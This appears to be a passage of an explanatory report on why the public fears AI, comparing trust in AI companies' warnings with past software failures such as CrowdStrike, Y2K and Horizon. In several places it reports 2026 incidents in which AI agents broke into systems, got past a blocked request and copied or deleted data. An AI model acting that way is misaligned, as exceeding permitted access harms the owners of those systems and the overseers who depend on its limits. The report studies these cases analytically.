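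Companies can also point to what they have given up to be cautious. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese state control. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the latest six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, since Amodei's description is about what Anthropic gives up and the estimate is about the benefit to everyone else. What Anthropic gives up is more relevant to judging whether Amodei means what he writes.

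That cost is hard to measure from outside the company. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which sceptics could take as proof that caution is good for business. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay.

### How much a distrusted statement should count

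Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a statement should change someone's mind. It starts from the odds that the danger is real, and multiplies them by how many times likelier the statement would be if the danger were real than if it were not:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (chance of the statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of the statement if it is not).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes the company would issue a warning in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 90 of them. It would also warn about 90 of the 900 safe ones. Only half of the warnings would be about dangerous models, so after hearing a warning, the listener should think there is a 50% chance of danger.

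A more cynical listener thinks the company would also warn about 60% of safe models, for publicity or to encourage regulation. The warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the listener's belief in the danger rises from 10% to about 14%. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how often a company would warn about a safe model.

A listener who suspects the company of hiding danger should react quite differently. The table is based on the assumptions that the company must either warn or reassure and that every listener starts at 10%.

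| What the listener thinks of the company | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candid | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Exaggerates danger | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Plays danger down | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Statements unrelated to the facts | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The two accusations have opposite consequences. Someone who agrees with Sacks should largely ignore Anthropic's warnings but take notice if the company says a model is safe. Someone who agrees with the protesters should doubt its reassurances but be alarmed by a warning, because a company that plays down danger would need a strong reason to issue one. People who think the companies say whatever suits them should stay at 10% in either case.

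In every row, a listener who distrusts the company is less afraid after a warning, and more afraid after a reassurance, than one who trusts it. If the company behaves as the listener expects, these effects cancel out, and the listener's average belief across many models stays at 10% in all four rows. Distrust of what companies say raises fear overall only if people discount reassurances more heavily than warnings.

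A person might hear a warning from one AI company and a reassurance from another. If the person treats them as equally weak evidence, they cancel out. But if the person thinks the warning is three times as likely when the danger is real, and the reassurance only 1.5 times as likely when it is not, the odds of danger double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the person's belief in the danger rises from 10% to 18%. A listener who takes every warning at face value and ignores every reassurance can only become more afraid. The same discounting of reassurances would apply when a company denies that hackers caused an outage.

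Distrust can also raise fear without affecting whether people believe what companies say. Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Suppose two people think a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm if its maker is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. The one who is 80% sure the maker is careful should put the overall risk at 8%, while the one who is only 20% sure should put it at 17%, even if the company has said nothing. The polls on trust mostly measure confidence that companies act responsibly, so they are better evidence that distrust raises fear in this way than that it does so through disbelief.

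### Whether people discount reassurance more

Paul Slovic, who helped develop the psychometric model of risk, argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news stories about the management of a nuclear power station near their homes, and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The only good news with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the station and have legal power to close it.

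Slovic thought that bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are definite and noticeable, while another day of safe operation hardly counts as an event. He also suggested that people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested a similar idea in experiments published in 2001. People had more confidence in research that found a health risk than in research that found none. If people treat AI companies' statements the same way, they will give more weight to warnings than to reassurances, as in the example that ended at 18%.

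But part of this asymmetry may come from what people already believe. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon applied Slovic's approach to genetically modified food in Britain in 2004. On average, bad news again affected trust more than good news did. However, people with clear views for or against such food tended to interpret events in line with those views. Bad news still had the greater effect among people whose views fell in between.

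Pew's polls show that many more Americans are mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited about it. If the British result holds in the US, more Americans will dismiss reassurance than dismiss warnings, while enthusiasts will do the reverse. Distrust would then increase both disagreement about AI and the average level of fear. The Gallup series fits Slovic's argument only loosely. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose gradually for two years and fell the next, but it remained above its 2023 level.

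Researchers could test the theory directly by showing randomly chosen groups the same AI warning attributed to different sources, such as an AI company, a university and a government agency, and then doing the same with a reassurance. If naming the company weakened the reassurance more than the warning, distrust would be raising fear as the theory predicts.

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were practical, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Many more students changed their minds when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students apparently remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers could reproduce this delayed effect only under certain conditions.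 If it applies to AI, a warning that people dismiss as marketing could still make them more afraid a month later.

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that even a criminal could persuade people when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, but he persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker ones. An AI company's warning should similarly persuade people who think it hurts the company's sales, but not those who think it wins customers or favorable rules. The argument over motives therefore affects how afraid people become, even if they learn nothing new about the technology.

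### What outside confirmation adds

An independent evaluator can help persuade people who distrust a company's warning. The company's warning raised the cynical listener's belief in the danger only from 10% to 14%, because the listener thought the warning was just 1.5 times as likely if the danger was real. Suppose an outside organisation then tests the model and also issues a warning, which the listener considers six times as likely if the danger is real. Multiplying the two ratios gives nine, which raises the listener's belief from the original 10% to 50%, the same level a single warning from a trusted company would have produced. A reassuring result from the evaluator would lower the listener's belief in the same way.

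This works only if the evaluator investigates independently. If it repeats what the company has told it, the second warning adds no evidence and belief should stay at 14%. The same is true when several newspapers report one press release. Outside scrutiny has already helped a company find something it had missed. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic's staff discovered the January break-in.

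In September Amodei proposed that companies admit evaluators with "employee-like access", and in November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

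Access is one of the main limits on such work. Outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to show them, and only for as long as it allows. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, it noted that the testing was done in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software around the model. The model may therefore have been able to do more than the tests showed. An evaluator with an employee's access can see far more, but may have to keep some of it confidential.

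Money can distort an evaluator's findings even when the evaluator has good access. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI companies that choose their own evaluators could put similar pressure on them to report favorable results, even without paying them.

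Government testers don't depend on a company's fees, but they depend on politicians, who may also want the industry to grow. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a role in promoting American competitiveness. Britain's institute has tested models before release largely by voluntary agreement with their makers. Official tests may also persuade fewer people than the testers hope. In the Anthropic survey, more than twice as many people trusted independent experts on AI as trusted the federal government.

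Evaluators can also test some claims more easily than others. They can examine records of what an agent did last month, but they have much less evidence about whether a model that doesn't exist yet will escape human control. If two evaluators disagree about that, people who judge by the worst credible estimate may become more afraid.

Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf objects to Amodei comparing METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, because bank regulators can call on serious government penalties. The citizens' board in Slovic's study impressed the students when it had legal power to close the power station. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power over an AI model.

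## How fear of AI compares with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and earlier failures

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's explanation of a failure without access to the company. On July 19, 2024, an update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm, crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. The computers recorded the crash, and Microsoft, which makes Windows, analysed some of those records and published its findings. The outage did far more economic damage than any known incident involving an AI agent, yet a layperson can understand the mistake that caused it.

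### One value too few

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. A program called the sensor runs on each customer's machine and compares activity there with descriptions of suspicious behaviour. Attackers often change their methods, so CrowdStrike sends new descriptions several times a day in small files, without replacing the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor began to examine named pipes, which programs use to pass data to each other. The specification allowed each check to test 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

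For five months the mismatch did no harm. Every description had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look up the 21st value. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard there, so they could not expose the problem. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new descriptions, one of which required a specific value in that position.

1. A checking program approved the new file because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
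2. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC without trying it on a small group of customers first.
3. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity between programs, the sensor looked for the 21st value and read the memory just past the end of its list of 20.
4. The sensor treated what it found there as the address of another piece of memory and tried to read that too. The address was invalid.
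5. Windows stopped the whole computer and showed a blue error screen.

If an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows can usually close it and carry on. But Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and kernel code can't simply fail and restart. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies work there because they can see activity across the whole machine and their software is harder for attackers to disable. Microsoft's analysis also shows that the driver checked that the address wasn't blank before using it. But the driver didn't check whether the list had a 21st entry.

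Falcon contains AI models, but they did not cause the crash. CrowdStrike says the faulty file contained behavioural heuristics, or rules of thumb, that are separate from the AI. A headline saying that AI security software had crashed computers around the world would have described the product correctly but misled readers about the cause.

Microsoft confirmed that Falcon's driver had tried to read invalid memory, and customers with their own crash records could repeat the analysis using free tools. Microsoft did not trace the error back to the file, which would have taken more debugging, so the explanation about 20 and 21 values comes mainly from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had hired two outside firms to review its code, but they had only just started. Even so, the public had better confirmation of CrowdStrike's account than it has had for most AI incidents.

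### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike corrected the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). The correction protected computers that had not yet downloaded the bad version. It did much less for those that had, because the sensor loads early in start-up and many machines crashed again before they could download the correction.

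Someone usually had to start each of these computers in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person often also needed a 48-digit recovery key. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person.

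Microsoft published repair scripts. It also released a tool that administrators could run from a USB stick, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says 8.5 Million Windows Devices Impacted by CrowdStrike Incident*. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

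Microsoft wrote that it receives crash reports only from customers who choose to send them, so there were fewer reports than affected machines. Some news reports later misread this to mean that Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines was too low.

Airlines had cancelled 5,117 flights worldwide when the analytics company Cirium made its count on the first day of the outage, according to Business Travel News' *Severe Technical Issue Disrupts Flights Globally*. That was 4.6% of the day's schedule, and the share in the United States was nearly 9%. Oxford Economics' *CrowdStrike update grounds thousands of flights* (2024) puts cancellations over three days at more than 10,000, affecting about 1.4 million passengers. Delta Air Lines, which recovered more slowly than its rivals, eventually cancelled 7,000 flights.

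The best-known estimate of the outage's cost is $5.4 billion, from the insurance company Parametrix. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that this covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion. The estimate leaves out small businesses, companies outside the US and passengers who missed a wedding or a holiday, so the full cost was surely higher.

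Insurance covered little of the losses. Fortune (2024) reported two estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion. CrowdStrike's own expenses from the incident, after insurance, were about $196 million by the end of April 2026, according to its financial filings. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of what the outage cost the Fortune 500, though it excludes the special terms CrowdStrike offered to retain customers.

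### The lawsuits in 2026

CrowdStrike has won most of the cases against it. Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed the claim that the company had defrauded shareholders by hiding poor testing. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the shareholders did not appeal in time, so the judgment is final.

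Airline passengers also lost their case against CrowdStrike. The court dismissed their claims because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services, CrowdStrike (2025) announced. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026. Neither the passengers' loss nor the shareholders' shows that CrowdStrike took proper care, since the passengers had sued under state law and the shareholders had to allege fraud convincingly.

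Delta's lawsuit is a more direct test of whether CrowdStrike was careless, because it accuses the company of gross negligence, among other things. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a Georgia judge let much of the case go ahead. According to the quarterly report CrowdStrike filed in June 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence.

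Delta's customers have also sued the airline over the disruption, and a federal judge has let them pursue some of their claims, according to Caulder's *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026). The US government has dropped its own inquiry into the disruption, iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. In July 2026 United Airlines was suing one of its insurers over $5 million of its losses, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Two years after the outage, companies were still arguing about who should pay for it, although engineers had explained the crash long before.

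### How people reacted

Travellers were the most visible victims. *Your flight was canceled thanks to the CrowdStrike outage* (Koenig, 2024) describes them posting pictures of crowds stuck at airports in Europe and the United States. Many people first blamed Microsoft, partly because a separate fault in its Azure cloud service had disrupted some airlines a few hours earlier.

Rumours also spread on X, where some posts claimed that a third world war had begun with a cyberattack and others blamed a plot by the World Economic Forum. A Belgian satirist, Vincent Flibustier, posted a doctored photo of himself at CrowdStrike's office and joked that he had pushed out a small update on his first day. Many people believed him. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had already said within hours that a defective update was responsible and that nobody had attacked the company.

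We can't tell from such posts how frightened the public was, because someone complaining from an airport might have been afraid of computers or just angry at an airline. A fair comparison with AI would need a poll from July or August 2024 that asked about fear of the outage itself.

Pew's long-running series provides some indirect evidence. Concern about AI was no higher in August 2024, the month after the outage, than a year earlier, so the outage apparently did not make people more worried about AI. Most people may have accepted that AI had nothing to do with the outage, or few may have thought about the connection.

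### Y2K, when the alarm came first

Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of CrowdStrike's software before the 2024 outage, so the public could only fear it afterward. Alarm about the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, began years before anything failed.

Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, such a program calculated the age of someone born in 1925 as 99 minus 25, or 74. In 2000, it would calculate 0 minus 25, or −25. Nobody knew how many banks, power stations and hospitals relied on such programs, so engineers had to search enormous amounts of old code. They either added the missing digits or changed the program to treat low numbers as years in the 2000s.

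The research firm Gartner estimated that this work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When the date arrived, very little happened. For a few days, a ground station could not process data from some American spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It gave 154 women wrong results, and nobody found the fault until late May.

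People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Many small businesses and countries such as Italy had prepared far less but had little more trouble. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs, argued in 2019 that the danger had been real and that engineers had averted it.

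Quiggin's comparison is the best evidence available, but the countries that started repairs late had two advantages. They depended less on old custom-built programs, and they benefited from repairs that others had paid for, because Microsoft and IBM sold the same corrected software everywhere. The repairs probably prevented many failures, since engineers found and fixed real faults in important systems. But the experience of those who prepared little suggests that most of those failures would have been manageable, and that some of the spending achieved very little.

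Public alarm had also faded before the deadline. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting major problems fell from about a third in December 1998 to less than a tenth a year later. People had heard banks and governments announce that the repairs were nearly finished, and they believed them. This is a fairly good example of information reducing fear, but the information was about what others had done to control the danger. Knowing how a computer stores a date had little to do with the decline, since most of these people had presumably not learned to program during that year.

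### Horizon, when too few people were suspicious

The British Post Office's Horizon system caused terrible harm because people in authority trusted it too much. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money.

Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000.

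More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, most of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. The Post Office told many who complained that nobody else was having problems. Courts in England presumed that a computer worked properly unless there was evidence that it didn't, and the subpostmasters could not get that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

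In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's faith in the system to insisting that the earth is flat. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once, and a public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Many of these bugs were discovered quickly, and Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of them within months. Disclosure took much longer because the people who knew most about the software reassured courts that it was reliable.

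Horizon shows that people can have good grounds for suspecting software, such as money vanishing from accounts they have kept honestly, without understanding what is wrong with it. Most subpostmasters couldn't explain the fault in the program, but those who blamed it were right. The case counts against the idea that technical ignorance produces exaggerated fear, though one case can't show that laypeople are usually right about faulty software.

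### AT&T, China and the sun

On February 22, 2024, many of AT&T's mobile customers in the United States woke up without a phone signal. Posts online blamed a Chinese cyberattack or a solar flare. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote that he did not know the cause, but that a Chinese attack before an invasion of Taiwan would be "100 times worse". A reader who was already suspicious could easily think he was blaming China for the outage, though he wasn't.

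Solar flares probably didn't cause the outage, although two strong flares within a few hours of it gave the theory some basis. Flares mainly disturb shortwave radio on the side of the earth that faces the sun, and the outage began before 3 a.m. in the central United States. A flare would likely have affected other carriers too, but Verizon and T-Mobile reported that their networks were working normally.

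AT&T said the same evening that it had made a mistake while expanding its network and that there had been no attack. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, published the details in July. An employee had connected a piece of equipment with the wrong settings during routine overnight maintenance. The network then disconnected every device as a protective measure. AT&T soon removed the equipment, but so many phones tried to reconnect at once that full service took at least 12 hours to return. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls and over 25,000 attempts to reach the emergency number 911.

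AI hardly featured in these rumours. When a widely used service fails without explanation, some users suspect a hidden enemy, and they seem to choose one already in the news. In early 2024 that was China. If similar rumours now mention AI, that may be more because AI is often in the news than because people misunderstand it.

### The five cases side by side

The table compares these four failures with the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026.

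| | Y2K | Horizon | AT&T | CrowdStrike | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it visible? | The date was known for decades; few failures followed | No, only as unexplained shortfalls in branch accounts | At once | At once | Rarely, even to the operator or the victim |
| Time to an explanation | Available years in advance | About 20 years | Same day; full report after five months | Hours; full analysis after 18 days | Up to seven months to discovery, then days or weeks |
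| Could engineers locate and fix the fault? | Yes, program by program | Yes, bug by bug | Yes | Yes | The faulty test set-up, yes; the model's behaviour, only in part |
| Who confirmed it? | Engineers in many organisations | A High Court judge and a public inquiry | The FCC | Microsoft, in part | Mostly the companies; Hugging Face and Australia for their own cases |
| Harm | Huge repair costs; scattered failures | Over 900 convictions; at least 13 possible suicides | Over 92 million blocked calls | About $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 | Unauthorised access; some copied and deleted data |
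| Was the system pursuing a goal? | No | No | No | No | Yes, one that people had set |

The last row shows the clearest difference. CrowdStrike's file did the same thing on every vulnerable machine and did no more damage once someone had deleted it. When the Medicare website blocked its request for information, OpenAI's agent kept going and found a way in without permission. Blocking access is enough to stop most software faults, but an agent may look for another way in. People who fear losing control of AI are therefore worried about something the other four cases cannot show.

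A system doesn't need a goal to cause a large failure, though. CrowdStrike's faulty file had none, and it crashed 8.5 million computers because they all received it within 78 minutes. AI models could fail in the same way. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and an update that makes it behave badly in a common situation could affect all of them on the same day. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group. An AI company can do the same with a new model, even without fully understanding how the model works.

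Repairs are harder to compare. CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list and wrote that this particular failure could not happen again. After Claude's break-ins, engineers could close the open internet connection with the same certainty, but they couldn't find a line of code that had made the model disregard evidence that its targets were real. They can retrain the model and check whether it does this less often, but that wouldn't prove that it can't do it again.

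The two cases are also similar, because in each the safety checks depended on the assumption that was wrong. CrowdStrike's testers assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values, and their tests could not have revealed that it didn't. Anthropic and its contractor assumed that their tests had no internet connection, so nobody watched for real attacks. Some of what went wrong with the AI agents was therefore an ordinary engineering failure that more knowledge of AI would not have prevented.

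### Is the fear out of proportion to the harm?

The harm AI has done so far makes a strong case against the public's fear. The known break-ins by AI agents killed nobody, and Anthropic's search found about one serious incident for every 120 million transcripts. In the CrowdStrike outage, a missing check in ordinary software cost large companies billions of dollars, and in an earlier failure an accounting program helped send innocent people to prison. Yet most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival.

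This argument covers only what agents have done, however, and other kinds of AI have a longer record of harm. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to select childcare benefit claims for inspection, and Amnesty International found that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. It was one part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

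These cases resemble Horizon because officials trusted a computer's output when they should have checked it. They make AI's record considerably worse than the agent incidents suggest. They still provide little support for the fear of extinction, and someone who worried only about superintelligent machines would have overlooked them.

The larger weakness of the argument is that a short record provides very little evidence about rare disasters. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been about 66%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it would have been about 96%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore almost as likely with a yearly risk of 1% as with no risk, although that difference in risk would matter greatly over a century.

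CrowdStrike shows the same problem with a much longer record. It had sent out files by the same method since Falcon began. If it had sent three a day for ten years, nearly 11,000 files would have gone out without causing a global outage. A customer who judged the risk from that record would have felt very safe on July 18, 2024, the day before the outage.

### Can past losses measure fear of future systems?

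People who defend the fear respond that it was never about past losses. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems, and nobody can estimate the damage a more capable model might do by adding up what weaker ones have done. This response is correct but incomplete. Past losses are a useful guide to car crashes because next year's cars and drivers will be much like this year's, but AI models are changing too quickly for their past losses to be as useful.

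The reply covers only some of what people fear, though. Many people who worry about AI are thinking of jobs, privacy or false information, where there is already evidence. Uncertainty about the future doesn't excuse a mistaken belief about what AI does today.

If past losses cannot show that future AI is safe, they can't show that it is dangerous either. The same argument would justify fear of any new technology, however harmless, because there will always be a later version that nobody has tested. Fear of a purely future danger can also last for as long as nothing happens.

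Y2K was also a fear about the future, but people could test for the problem in advance. Engineers set a computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watched what happened at midnight. They knew the mechanism and the date, so people would find out soon after January 1, 2000 whether the fear was justified. Nobody can test an AI model from 2030 today, and there is no date by which the predicted catastrophe would have to happen.

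The nearest equivalent is to test current models in situations that resemble the feared ones, for example by giving an agent a task it can complete only by exceeding its permissions. The break-ins of 2026 were unplanned tests of this sort. The models acted recklessly in them, which supports part of the fear about future systems, because a more capable model with the same tendency could do more harm. Later models may not keep the tendency, since developers are trying to remove it.

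People who fear future AI systems should therefore be able to name results that would reduce their fear. One such result would be a fall in break-ins per million agent runs over several years, provided that companies searched their records thoroughly and models became more capable during that time. If the rate rose instead, people who think the fear is exaggerated should count that as evidence against their view, even if no single break-in cost as much as the faulty file CrowdStrike released in 2024.

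## The outages of November 2026 and what people thought caused them

Six large American organisations suffered computer failures between November 12 and 17, 2026. The known causes are as ordinary as those of the CrowdStrike and AT&T outages in 2024. But these failures followed four months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, and many Americans suspected an attack. Pollsters asked about that suspicion within days, so the evidence of what people believed is better than it was for the 2024 outages.

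### Six failures in six days

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) lists the causes given by Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. Stone and colleagues cover the last two failures in the table, at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

| Date | What failed | Stated or reported cause |
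|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft: Outlook email and other office services | A months-old bug, more traffic than usual and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | FAA: radio and radar links, which led to a nationwide halt to departures | A flood of network traffic that destabilised older equipment |
| November 16 | Chase: delays to transactions involving other banks | An internal software bug |
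| November 16 | United: short delays to departing flights | A "technology problem" |
| November 17 | Apple: staff sign-in, shops and some consumer services | An internal update |
| November 17 | NSA: a classified internal network | None given |

The NSA failure became public through an unnamed source, who told Stone and colleagues that the agency had asked some staff to come in late.

The failures at Microsoft and the FAA were both cascades, in which one overloaded part pushes its work onto others until they fail too. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share 800 between them. If three stop, the other seven receive about 114 each, which is over their limit. Users whose requests fail then try again, which adds more traffic. A server that restarts receives the whole backlog at once. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading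 failures had been happening for decades. She compared them to a broken traffic light that gridlocks a whole district.

AT&T's network had the same trouble in 2024, when millions of phones tried to reconnect at once. Overloaded networks tend to fail this way whatever overloaded them, so two cascades in one week can look like the work of one attacker even if they have separate causes.

### The router in Arkansas

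The FAA stopped departures across the country from about 3:54 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. Controllers never lost radar or radio completely, but both became unreliable. CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reports that the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports.

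Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that more than 10,000 flights were delayed that Friday. Airlines eventually cancelled over 16,000 flights, more than the estimated number cancelled worldwide in the first three days of the CrowdStrike outage.

The full explanation took 18 days. On December 1 the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the agency had completed its root cause analysis. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* gives his account:

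1. In October, technicians tried to install a new router at a radio communications centre in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. A technician came back on November 13, struggled again and "ultimately forced through" the installation.
3. The technician did not know that the fibre-optic line to the new router had a fault.
4. The trouble cascaded onto a backup copper line and set off what Bedford called "essentially a firestorm" of messages.

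L3Harris, the FAA's main telecommunications contractor, had published its own findings a day earlier. It blamed two types of router that did not work properly together, and said a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It also asked the router's manufacturer to change the software. Bedford put more weight on the bad installation and the faulty line. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had already criticised L3Harris in public.

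The two accounts differ over who should take the blame, but in both, a flood of messages followed work on the network and there was no attacker. Their agreement that there was no attacker is quite strong evidence, because an attack would have given both organisations a better excuse.

The government's first explanation was less accurate. On the evening of the outage, officials blamed ageing equipment, and Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working. The trouble actually began when a technician installed a new router, although it spread over an old copper line. The Trump administration was then asking Congress for billions of dollars to replace old air traffic equipment, so it had a motive to emphasise the equipment's age. People had reason to doubt the official explanation, even if they were wrong to suspect hackers.

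Reporters also asked about SMART, an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced to give controllers recommendations. Duffy said it could not have affected the outage because it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process flight and radar data for controllers. He could rule it out that evening, before anyone knew the cause, because a program can't disrupt equipment it can't reach. The later findings about the router support his answer.

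Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the same evening that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI. His statement was much weaker evidence than Bedford's account, which explains how the failure happened without an attack. The investigation had barely started when Mullin spoke, and operators of AI agents had taken months to notice some of the agents' break-ins.

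### Panic buying and talk of AI agents

According to Walker, people online immediately suspected an "AI agent doomsday". Stone and colleagues describe other posts that treated the failures as a warning of a vague future cataclysm. They think the lack of quick, clear answers gave conspiracy theorists an opportunity.

Shoppers also bought so much more water, batteries and long-lasting food at Costco, a chain of warehouse stores, that analysts raised their target for its share price from $1,100 to $1,150. By Sunday, November 15, most of its expensive generators had sold out online. Stone and colleagues call this panic buying, but the purchases don't show what the buyers thought had happened. A household might buy the same supplies whether it feared hackers, AI or another badly installed router.

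The government's messages were hard to follow. On November 13 Mullin reported no evidence of AI interference. Three days later he suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. The statements are compatible, because a company can damage its own systems with faulty AI-written code without being attacked, but a listener could easily have thought that he had changed his mind. President Trump dismissed the failures at Chase and Microsoft, saying "It's life", while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that criminals and state-backed hackers wanted to automate attacks with AI.

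### What the polls asked

Suspicion of an attack extended beyond viral posts. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a survey of 1,050 likely voters on November 18, 19 and 22, in which 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were not sure.

It is still poor evidence about fear of AI, because none of the three reported answers mentions AI. Respondents who suspected a cyberattack may have been thinking of China, Russia, criminals or an AI agent. Someone who thinks AI models are harmless chatbots could have chosen that answer.

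The reported answers also leave out the possibility that the outages had a shared cause but no attacker. A voter who thought that American companies had all neglected their old computers, or had all been changing their software too quickly, would not call the outages a coincidence or blame hackers. Some of these people probably said they weren't sure, and others may have chosen the cyberattack because it was the only answer in which the failures were connected. The 46% may therefore overstate how many people were confident that an enemy was responsible. Rasmussen conflated a connection with an attack when it wrote in its headline that 46% "think glitches are no coincidence".

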